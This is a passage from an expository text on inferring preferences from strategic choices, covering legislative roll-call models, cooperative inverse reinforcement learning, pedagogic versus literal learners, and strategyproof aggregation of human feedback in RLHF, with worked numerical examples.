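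How much it absorbs depends on how sharply the vote divides the chamber. Suppose there is no party pressure, the cutpoint is 0, and ideal points are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with Democrats on the left and Republicans on the right. If the probability of choosing the right-hand option rises gradually, reaching 84% for a member at 1, the fitted line gives Republicans a spurious party effect of 2 percentage points. If it rises steeply, reaching 84% for a member at one third, the spurious effect is 27 points.

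Cox and Poole simulated 500 votes without party pressure, matching the error rates of real voting. The Snyder-Groseclose regression showed significant party effects in 209 of them. For the House of 1977 to 1979, Snyder and Groseclose found party effects on 56% of close votes. Cox and Poole kept the ideal points from lopsided votes, replaced the straight line with a suitable curve, and found effects on 28%, which is still far more than the 5% that chance would produce.

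Even a correct estimate of the party effect doesn't show who applied the pressure. Cox and Poole write the net force that separates the parties as

Q = (π_DD + π_RR) − (π_DR + π_RD),

where π_DD is the pressure that Democrats put on Democrats, π_DR is the pressure that Democrats put on Republicans, and so on. Q can be zero when all four pressures are large. Krehbiel, in the *Appendix to "The Coefficient of Party Influence"*, makes this objection to Snyder and Groseclose's result on gun control. Finding no party effect there may mean that the leaders stood aside, or that their efforts cancelled out. Nor does a positive effect show that the majority party disciplined its own members, which is how many readers had understood it.

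### A cutpoint for each party

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal kept the S-shaped curve and gave each party its own cutpoint:

P(yea) = Λ(β(x − α_D)) for Democrats and Λ(β(x − α_R)) for Republicans.

This is equivalent to the equation with a bribe, because moving the Democrats' cutpoint from α to α_D has the same effect as giving every Democrat b = β(α − α_D). Suppose yea is the right-hand option, the slope β is 4, and party pressure puts the Democrats' cutpoint at 0.3 and the Republicans' at −0.3. A Democrat at 0.1 then has a 31% chance of voting yea, while a Republican at the same point has an 83% chance.

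McCarty and colleagues reasoned that if parties matter, a model with two cutpoints should classify noticeably more votes correctly than a model with one. They found only a slight improvement and concluded that Snyder and Groseclose had exaggerated the effect of party.

Snyder and Groseclose replied that counting correct classifications severely understates party influence. One reason may be that pressure often strengthens a member's existing leaning. If it raises her probability of voting yea from 60% to 90%, both models predict a yea, so the second cutpoint adds no correct classifications.

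The more serious problem is that a constant pressure can't be seen at all. If every vote has the same slope and a member feels the same b each time, then

β(x − α) + b = β((x + b/β) − α).

A member with ideal point x who is under party pressure b votes just like an unpressured member at x + b/β, where β is the slope. With β = 2 and b = 1, a pressured Republican at 0.5 looks the same as a sincere Republican at 1. The shift b/β is the p in Clinton's equation x* = x + p. A second cutpoint adds nothing, because the first estimate of the ideal point already includes the pressure. As Cox and Poole observe, methods that estimate ideal points from all the votes detect only how pressure varies from one vote to another.

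Cox and Poole acknowledge that their own test has the same limitation. For each vote, they compare the actual gap between the parties with the gap they would expect from the members' ideal points, and check whether it is surprisingly large or small. Between 1877 and 1999, surprising gaps were more common than chance would allow in every House but one. By a stricter standard, however, they found no evidence of party effects in the Houses of 1897 to 1909, which historians regard as some of the most disciplined on record. Speakers were then so powerful that people called them czars. Cox and Poole attribute the result to party pressure that hardly varied.

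The test is more useful for comparing types of vote. From 1973 to 1999, about 11 more members departed from their expected votes on ordinary procedural questions than on questions of substance, and about 15 more on the special rules that govern debate on a bill. When Cox and Poole allowed for two policy dimensions, the estimates for procedural and organisational votes fell to between 4 and 12. Differences of that size are enough to change results in a closely divided House, but they are much smaller than the first findings suggested.

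### Who proposed the motion

In parliamentary systems there is a more direct clue to the tactical motive, which is the name of whoever proposed the motion. Bräuninger, Müller and Stecker (2016), in *Modeling Preferences Using Roll Call Votes in Parliamentary Systems*, model each vote as a response to both policy and tactics, and let the weight of the two depend on the proposer and the kind of motion. In simplified form, the idea is

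P(yea) = Λ(β(x − α) + γm),

where m is 1 if the motion comes from the member's own side and −1 if it comes from the other side, and γ is the strength of the tactical motive for that kind of motion.

Suppose an opposition member mildly likes a government bill, so that the policy part of the formula is 1. If she voted sincerely, she would support it with probability 73%. With γ = 3, the probability drops to 12%, but it would be 98% if her own party had proposed the same text. The model can separate her tactics from her views because γ changes sign with the proposer while her ideal point stays fixed.

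Bräuninger and colleagues analysed 2,174 votes in German state legislatures and 3,295 in the House of Commons. They found that tactics may matter more than policy, and that the tactical motive varies in strength with the importance of the motion. On bills from individual backbenchers, the motive can reverse. Moderate parties almost always reject proposals from anti-system parties, whatever the content. Such votes provide no information about the moderates' ideal points, and including them as sincere votes would make the estimates worse.

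The method's weak point is that proposers choose what to propose. Governments tend to bring motions that their own members like and the opposition dislikes. If they did so every time, γ and the policy term would rise and fall together, and it would be impossible to tell from the data which of them had moved the votes. The method therefore depends on exceptions, such as opposition motions that the government could have written, or parties that change sides after an election, as Labour did in 1997. Dewan and Spirling's model also implies that the opposition's tactics depend on where current policy lies and how far the parties overlap, neither of which can be inferred from the proposer's name.

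### Working back from an equilibrium

All these methods attach b to a party or a proposer. They don't derive it from what a member expects other people to do, although expectations drive the whole of Dewan and Spirling's example. A more general approach is quantal response equilibrium, which the political scientist Richard McKelvey and the economist Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. The probability that person i chooses option a is

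e^(λUᵢ(a)) divided by the sum of e^(λUᵢ(a′)) over all her options a′,

where Uᵢ(a) is her expected payoff from a, given the probabilities with which everyone else chooses. This is the noisily rational rule from machine learning, with λ in place of β. The difference is that each person's probabilities depend on everyone else's, so one has to solve for all of them together. As λ grows and the noise vanishes, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only her own choice.

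Suppose two members both want an unpopular tax rise to pass, and one yea is enough. Passage is worth 4 to each of them, voting yea costs 1 in angry letters, and λ = 1. If the other member votes yea with probability q, a yea is worth 4 − 1 and a nay is worth 4q. In equilibrium, then,

q = Λ(4(1 − q) − 1),

which gives q = 0.62. Each of them votes for the bill 62% of the time and otherwise hopes that the other will do it. A learner that assumed sincerity would put the value of passage at ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5, an eighth of the true figure. If a third colleague were certain to vote yea, the first two would support the bill only 27% of the time, and the same learner would conclude that they had turned against it.

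In inverse game theory, the learner runs the calculation backwards, assuming that the observed choices form an equilibrium and looking for payoffs that would produce them. Here the 27% gives the cost of a yea, because ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. The 62% then gives the value of passage as 4. Neither figure alone is enough to recover both payoffs, since each supplies only one equation. The third colleague's certain vote helps because it removes the value of passage from one of the equations.

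Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends this to people who act over time and respond to one another. Later rewards count, as in ordinary IRL, but they now depend on how the others behave. A typical procedure starts with a candidate reward function for each person, computes the resulting equilibrium, compares it with the recorded behaviour and adjusts the reward functions. If a driver brakes whenever another car approaches a junction, the procedure may then attribute this to an expectation that the other driver won't stop, rather than to a preference for driving slowly.

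However, the same payoffs can support more than one equilibrium. If the two members chose three times as reliably, with λ = 3, there would be one equilibrium in which both voted yea 69% of the time, and another in which the first almost always voted yea and the second did so only 5% of the time, relying on her colleague's vote. In the second equilibrium, two people with identical preferences would have nearly opposite records. A learner that assumed the wrong equilibrium would misread their preferences, though it can avoid some of these errors by estimating each person's vote probabilities from the data instead of solving for them.

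Estimating those probabilities requires watching the same game many times. Clinton and Meirowitz thought quantal response equilibrium was promising for laboratory voting experiments, which researchers can repeat, and for international relations, where a researcher can argue that many pairs of countries are playing the same game. But they judged it unlikely to help researchers who study legislatures. A legislature goes through each agenda once, so the researcher sees a single yea or nay from each member and can't estimate how often that member would vote each way.

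Ordinary estimates of ideal points also pool votes that occur only once, but they can do so because the spatial model treats every vote as the same kind of choice between two positions. Pooling strategic votes would require a similar assumption about the game, for instance that every government bill at Westminster is another round of the game Dewan and Spirling describe. That is plausible for some bills, but the result would depend heavily on the assumption.

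Repetition is less of a problem with labellers, who may each make thousands of comparisons under the same rules. Quantal response equilibrium, however, assumes that people correctly anticipate how often others will choose each option. Legislators who have worked together for years might come close to that, but a labeller who never sees anyone else's answers, and knows little about how developers will combine them with her own, has much less information to predict from. If she still acts strategically, as she may, the learner would have to estimate her guess about the game along with her preferences.

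## The case for treating people as teachers

A person who knows that a machine is learning from her, and wants it to succeed, may pick the action that best reveals what she wants, even if she wouldn't otherwise have picked it. Unlike party pressure or protest, this strategic choice can make her preferences easier to infer.

### A game with one payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, which depends on a quantity θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human. Neither player gets extra reward for teaching or learning, so the human has a reason to teach only because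 a robot that knows θ will get more reward for both of them.

From the start, the robot has a fixed goal of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell defends this design by arguing that people can't necessarily put their values and needs into words, so a machine that serves them has to remain uncertain about their objectives.

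Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the human acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that acting this way is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

Their main example, which Russell retold in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She chooses to make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The machine watches, then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

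If she were alone, she would make two clips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, when all three choices are worth the same. Suppose the machine assumes she acts this way and starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. If she makes two clips, it infers that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so it expects 90 clips to be worth 67.5 and makes them. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5. Then 90 clips would be worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

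She can work this out in advance and add up what each choice would bring:

| She makes | Worth | The machine then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two clips | 2θ | 90 clips | 90θ | 92θ |
| one of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |

Two clips are better than one of each only if 92θ is more than 51, so θ must be above 51/92, or about 0.554. Similarly, two staples are best only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between these values, she should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, for example, her own items are then worth 1 instead of the 1.02 she would get from two staples, but the machine makes goods worth 50 instead of 45.9.

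A machine that takes her literally is therefore wrong to conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. The mistake does no harm in this game, because 50 of each is the best output for every θ in the range, but it could do harm later. Suppose θ is 0.55 and the machine's next job is to make either 100 clips, worth 55, or 100 staples, worth 45. If it uses 0.5, it will value the two options equally and have no reason to ask which she prefers, as it would if it used the whole range.

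Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove that acting as if alone isn't always the human's best response, even when the robot expects her to act that way. They then tested the idea on a simulated grid with areas of high and low reward. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator visited the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly drawn reward settings, the robot learned better from the instructive demonstrations on all three measures.

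The robot in these simulations ran a standard IRL method that assumed nobody was teaching it, so the whole gain came from the demonstrator. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger games in which both sides adapt. In these games the human teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she ends up with more reward. But a programmer can choose only the robot's strategy. An optimal solution of this kind describes what two players could do if they agreed on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

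### How people show what they know

People change their behaviour when they have a reason to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments and analysed the results of 59 in the first and 58 in the second. In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid that had three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half earned one based on how well a partner who didn't know the goal did after seeing their moves.

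One goal lay above and to the right of the start. Going up first was the clearer route to it, because a player who went right first initially seemed to be heading for another goal in the lower right corner. For the two goals that offered this kind of choice, people who were showing the task took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing it.

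In the second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. Those in the showing group also earned the points a partner won on a different grid after watching them. The showing group visited a wider variety of safe tiles and often went back and forth over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. This would look odd to an observer who assumed they were only trying to reach the goal, but it didn't measurably reduce their own points. When Ho and colleagues ran a standard IRL algorithm on the paths, it recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group's paths than from the other group's.

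In both experiments, participants' pay depended partly on their partner's success, so the results show what people do when their aims match the learner's. The learner was also supposed to be another person, and people may be less able to predict how a machine will interpret a detour.

A good teacher also has to consider what the learner is able or willing to do. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studied algorithms that teach a learner with its own constraints. In its grid world, a star is worth 1 and a plus sign 0.9. A teacher who ignores the learner goes to the nearest star and stays there. A learner that avoids certain squares near the stars can't copy this, and its average reward is 0.01. If the teacher allows for the constraint and demonstrates the best behaviour the learner can manage, the same learner gets 7.20. Without constraints, the learner gets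 about the same reward from either teacher, at 7.99 and 8.00.

This kind of help makes preferences harder to infer. The considerate teacher still values stars more than plus signs, but her demonstrations steer the learner to the plus signs. An observer who took them at face value would get her ranking wrong, and a second learner without the first learner's constraint would settle for plus signs. Her demonstrations reveal her preferences only to someone who knows which learner she had in mind.

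The teachers in this study were algorithms, and in the main comparison they had exact information about the learner's constraints. Without that information, they had to adjust each new lesson based on what the learner did after the last one.

### When the learner can't tell who is teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that it is riskier for a learner to assume that people are teaching it than to assume that they are not, even though the gains from teaching suggest that it should expect to be taught. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her objective, and a literal learner assumes that people do this. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal learner, and a pedagogic learner assumes that people are pedagogic.

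Suppose a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from watching a person whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees the person keep to the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, puts it at zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass. If the person was in fact literal, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence. If she was pedagogic, the literal robot is less confident than it should be, but it still correctly concludes that grass is probably forbidden.

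Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and the pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and the pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff that both players share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has three steps. First, R₁ is by definition the robot's best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with R₀ can't help. Second, teaching is an improvement for the human when she faces R₀, so switching to acting literally can't help either. Third, R₀ is the best response to a literal human, so R₁ can't do better with that human. The human needn't teach perfectly, as long as her teaching does at least as well as acting literally would.

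It follows that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The literal robot also has the better worst case, since its lowest payoff is U(H₀, R₀) and the pedagogic robot's is U(H₀, R₁). But the theorem doesn't determine which robot does better on average. Suppose the pedagogic robot got 10 with a pedagogic human and 4 with a literal one, while the literal robot got 6 and 5. If half of all people were teachers, the pedagogic robot would average 7 and the literal robot 5.5. A designer who was fairly confident that users were teaching could accept the theorem and still build the pedagogic robot.

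The case for the literal robot therefore depends largely on data. Milli and Dragan ran both robots on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment and counted how often each identified the right reward function out of the eight. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though not significantly. On this evidence, the pedagogic robot had no advantage, whatever the share of teachers.

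The reason seems to be that real people don't teach as the model expects. With simulated teachers who followed the model, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal one. The literal model fit 89.7% of the participants who were only doing the task better, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group of teachers in which only 70% followed the model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate at 90%, so the participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

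A natural remedy is a better model of how people teach. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They also show that a model can predict actions better and yet be worse for inferring preferences. Suppose three people like grass and six dislike it, and one liker and two dislikers take a winding path. Under both model A and model B, a third of likers take this path, which is correct. Under model A, a third of dislikers also take it, which is correct too, but under model B two thirds do. Model A makes the recorded paths four times as probable. But if the learner assumes that likers and dislikers are equally common, seeing the winding path leads it to even odds under model A, and to the true odds of two to one on "dislikes grass" under model B.

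Model B succeeds here only because its error offsets the learner's error about how common each group is. If the learner had the proportions right, model A would do better. The example is still a reason to be wary of choosing between models of strategic behaviour by how well they fit the recorded actions.

### Recent work on teaching machines

If interpreting people as teachers is risky, Milli and Dragan suggest making it easier for people to teach a literal learner instead. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) tried this with comparisons in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. Usually the learner picks two options and asks which is better. Because it doesn't know the answer, its question can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average, by their measure of information. A teacher who builds the pair herself knows the answer, so she can choose a pair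 that rules out three quarters.

In simulations with 10 to 30 reward features, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach a set level of accuracy. With teachers who always knew what it had already learned, it needed about 0.8. When four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, it needed about 1.1, because they repeated what it already knew. This fell to about 0.95 when the learner showed each teacher what that teacher was most likely to be wrong about.

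The results were less striking in a study where 101 people taught a simulated robot to lay a table. Each participant alternated with a hidden co-teacher. The robot was more accurate when it gave people this kind of targeted correction than when it told them nothing, but the effect was small, at 0.30 standard deviations of the difference between conditions. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran rounds in which the robot chose the questions, but didn't analyse them, so the halving of effort has only been shown with simulated teachers.

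People vary a great deal in how they would teach without such a structure. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included praise, corrections, demonstrations, maps of the room and deliberate silence. Some people judged the robot against the task, and others against its own earlier attempts. A teacher who compared the robot with its earlier attempts might praise a clumsy push because it was less clumsy than the last one. A learner that treated the praise as a reward would conclude that she wanted clumsy pushes. Hilpert and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers used feedback as a message about what to do, not as a score. Their own participants described how they would help but didn't teach a robot.

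The same person may not teach consistently either. Working out what a learner knows takes effort, as *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* points out, and rules of thumb take less. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, found that people change how they think when they teach to avoid mental effort. A labeller who has already made hundreds of comparisons that day is presumably not designing each answer to help the learner. This favours the literal learner, at least as a default.

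### If the aims differ

Every argument for the pedagogic learner assumes that the person wants the learner to succeed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that the human and the machine in such games share a goal and differ mainly in what they know. Milli and Dragan's defence of the literal learner needs the same assumption, because their proof counts any improvement for the human as an improvement for the robot.

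The paperclip game shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the machine works for her employer, who values a clip at 0.4 and a staple at 0.6. She gets a commission on clips and cares about nothing else, so she makes two clips. The machine then makes 90 more, worth 36 to the employer, when 90 staples would have been worth 54. From her two clips, a literal machine infers that θ is above 0.5, while a pedagogic machine infers that it is above 0.554, which is further from the true value of 0.4. The pedagogic machine makes the larger error because it assumes she is an honest teacher who would have made one of each if clips and staples were close in value.

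A learner could try to judge from the incentives whether a person is teaching it. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) sets out a test of this ability in language models. In a translation exercise, another player either corrects the model on purpose or reveals her own translation by accident, and the payoffs make the two either partners or rivals. In practice, though, the learner may not know what a person stands to gain, and labellers who all want the model to turn out well may still disagree about what that means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of groups with competing objectives to later work. They suggested an approach similar to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result.

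## The case for making honesty pay

Designers who model strategy, or who treat people as teachers, take people's incentives as given and try to interpret the resulting choices. Designers could instead change the incentives by picking a strategyproof rule, under which no one can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever others do. They could then read each choice as sincere without modelling anyone's tactics. But most ordinary learning rules give people a reason to mislead the designer.

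### A buyer who refuses a good price

Suppose a shop offers a customer an item this week and another next week, each worth 10 to her. The first price is 6. If she buys, the shop infers that she values the item highly and charges 9 next time. If she refuses, it charges 4. Buying both times gains her 4 + 1 = 5, while refusing first and buying later gains her 6. So she refuses the first offer, and a learner that takes her refusal as sincere would wrongly conclude that the item is worth less than 6 to her.

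Economists call this the ratchet effect. People hold back when they expect a good performance or a high payment to bring them worse terms later. The effect also appears in economic planning, labour contracts, regulation and taxation. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) surveys the commercial version, in which firms use customers' past purchases to decide what to offer them and at what price.

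The shop loses by learning this way. It collects 4 from the customer, but if it could promise to charge 6 in both weeks whatever she did, she would buy twice and it would collect 12. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* attributes the loss to the seller's inability to commit to ignoring what it learns. In one equilibrium of that model, the seller never sets a first price that would reveal anything about the buyer's value. In another, it may set a first price below the lowest value she could have, so her purchase reveals nothing.

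A learner can also avoid the problem by never using a person's choices against her. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) points out that a pricing rule is automatically strategyproof if a new buyer arrives each time and prices depend only on earlier buyers. But the same buyers return to electronic exchanges repeatedly, and an assistant meant to adapt to its user has to learn from that user. Basing each person's outcome only on other people's choices also wouldn't help with labellers who care about what others get from the model.

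Impatience makes honesty more attractive. If the customer counts next week's gains at a fraction δ of this week's, buying is worth 4 + δ and refusing is worth 6δ, so she refuses only if δ is above 0.8. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* proved that without some discounting, no seller can make its average loss per round shrink towards zero. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) gave an algorithm that deters buyers from refusing prices below their value and keeps the seller's loss within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

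Delay is one possible deterrent to refusing. If δ is 0.9, refusing is still worthwhile over two weeks, since it is worth 5.4 and buying is worth 4.9. But if there is a third week, and the shop repeats the price of 6 after a first refusal before dropping to 4, the customer has to wait two weeks for her bargain, which is then worth 4.86. Buying at once and paying 9 in each later week is worth 5.71, so she buys.

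In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the person has no such reason to hide her value, because she and the robot share the same payoff. But labellers who train a single model compete for influence over it.

### Pooled labels as an election

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model, without recording who preferred what. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins.

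The proof rests on a property of the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite, the best fit satisfies

Σ_b Λ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b)

for every answer a, where r_a is its fitted reward, p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and the sums run over all the answers. The left side rises with r_a, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher reward.

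With three options, the Borda count amounts to giving 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. Suppose three labellers rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. The two can change the winner by moving A to the bottom:

| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two report B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| The three also respond, with A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 |

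The lie is hard to spot because the two labellers misreport only A against C and tell the truth about the other two pairs. Three of the five labellers still choose A over B, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the comparisons puts B's reward about 0.3 above A's. If the majority retaliates, the model ranks A first again but puts C above B, although all five labellers like C least.

People may have good reasons to misreport. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority needs the information badly. Each comparison has the same weight however much the labeller cares, so a poor student can add support for answers that mention the grants only by misreporting another preference. For example, she could rank the main competing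 answer below answers she likes even less.

### The limit on voting rules

A different voting rule wouldn't remove the problem altogether. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that always pick one winner from three or more options, where voters may rank the options in any order and every option wins under some set of reports. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting between two options, where voters can't gain by misreporting because a vote for the option they like less can only help it win.

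Gibbard later extended the result to rules that involve chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over rules in which one person chooses and rules in which only two outcomes are possible.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) applied Gibbard's theorem to robots in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In their setting, several people each demonstrate a task, and a robot infers their rewards and acts to maximise the total. The theorem covers this robot because a demonstration works like a vote.

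Misleading the robot is also easy. A common form of IRL makes the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. If one member of a household sets the heating to 18 degrees and another wants 21, the second can set it to 24 to bring the average to 21. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can find such a demonstration quickly even when the task has many steps, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent this. In a companion paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) computed one simulated person's best demonstration against two different partners. She did best by being honest when the partner valued something that she valued too, but did better by misleading the robot when the partner cared only about something that was worthless to her.

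### Demonstrations that are costly to fake

Fickinger and colleagues propose to escape the theorem by learning from actions that matter to the person who takes them. She then maximises

β × (the value to her of her own action) + (the value to her of the robot's action),

where β measures how much her own action counts. Suppose she and the robot each make one choice, and she values every option at a whole number between 0 and M. A misleading choice costs her at least β, because it is at least one point worse than her favourite. It can't gain her more than M from the robot. If β is larger than M, she should be honest under any rule at all. When values needn't be whole numbers, β has to be larger than M divided by the smallest gap between a person's favourite option and her next best.

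Smaller values of β help too. With three voters, three options and a plurality vote, a third of all possible preferences give a voter some reason to watch what the others are doing. When β is 1, so that her own action counts as much as the robot's, the share falls to a ninth. In a grid-world simulation, however, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100.

That is a serious limitation, because people usually train a machine to do far more than they do themselves. In the companion paper, Fickinger and colleagues note that a demonstration matters less the more often the robot will act afterwards. A labeller's comparison has no direct consequences for her, so β is close to zero. The method suits a robot that watches people at their normal work. Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, learned from Twitter, and pranksters taught it to post racist comments within a day. Fickinger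 and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has bad consequences for its writer.

Honest demonstrations may still leave out information the robot needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option is best for the pair, with a total value of 0.8, but neither person would ever demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues address this by letting people take turns choosing and having the robot carry out each option only once for each person. Because people would rather have good things sooner, they choose options in order of preference and so reveal their whole ranking. Even then, the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare the robot achieves grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

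### One strategic labeller

RLHF lacks this natural penalty for lying, so its designers have to rely on the rule that combines the labels to discourage it. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a model with k labellers in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, such as its length or the number of sources it cites, and the weights are private. She compares the two answers in each of n pairs, with the usual Bradley-Terry randomness, and may use her true weights or any others. The aim is to learn the policy with the highest average reward across all labellers.

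Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another cares only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features. Answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both labellers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the learner chooses A. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, A appears to be worth 0.5 while B still appears to be worth 0.75. The learner then chooses B, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

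The damage can be much larger. In an example adapted from the paper's proof, ten labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Answer A scores almost 10 on accuracy and 0 on everything else, so its total worth is almost 10. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy and 0.1 on humour. It also scores slightly higher than A's accuracy score on a feature nobody cares about, such as the number of semicolons. The eleventh labeller claims to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 1. The learner adds up the reported rewards and picks B, whose true total worth is 0.1.

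This example is a worst case. The eleventh labeller has to know roughly what the others want and find an irrelevant feature with enough room to exaggerate. The other ten must have preferences weak enough for one strong claim to outweigh them all. The example also uses a method that estimates each labeller's weights separately and maximises a cautious estimate of their average, whereas standard RLHF pools the labels.

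However, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. They turn an election into a labelling problem by giving each option its own feature. A labeller gets a reward of 1 from her favourite, slightly less than 1 from her second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof learner would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

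Suppose there are ten labellers and the rule always follows the first. She likes A best and B almost as much, while the other nine love B and get almost nothing from A. The rule picks A, worth about 1 in total, when B is worth nearly 10. Following a randomly chosen labeller instead doesn't help in general. If each labeller has a different favourite and all ten like the same second choice almost as much, the rule always picks someone's favourite, which is again worth about 1 in total, when the shared second choice is worth nearly 10.

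### The median rule

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the learner can set each feature independently of the others, so that any combination of brevity, humour and sources within fixed limits is possible. Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. For each labeller separately, find the weights that make her comparisons most probable.
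2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that are plausible given the number of comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

A median is much harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose five labellers put weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4 on brevity. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so either rule favours short answers. If the first labeller claims −30, the average drops to −4.8 and the learner switches to long answers, but the median stays at 1. She could move the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which would raise it when she wants it lower. In the semicolon example, ten of the eleven labellers put no weight on semicolons,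 so the median is zero and the false claim has no effect.

The assumption that the learner can set each feature freely is essential. Under this assumption, the learner sets a feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative, so a labeller gains nothing by lying about one feature to influence another. Such a lie worked in the example with brevity and sources because the two features were tied together. Features of real answers are often tied together too. For instance, an answer with more sources usually has to be longer.

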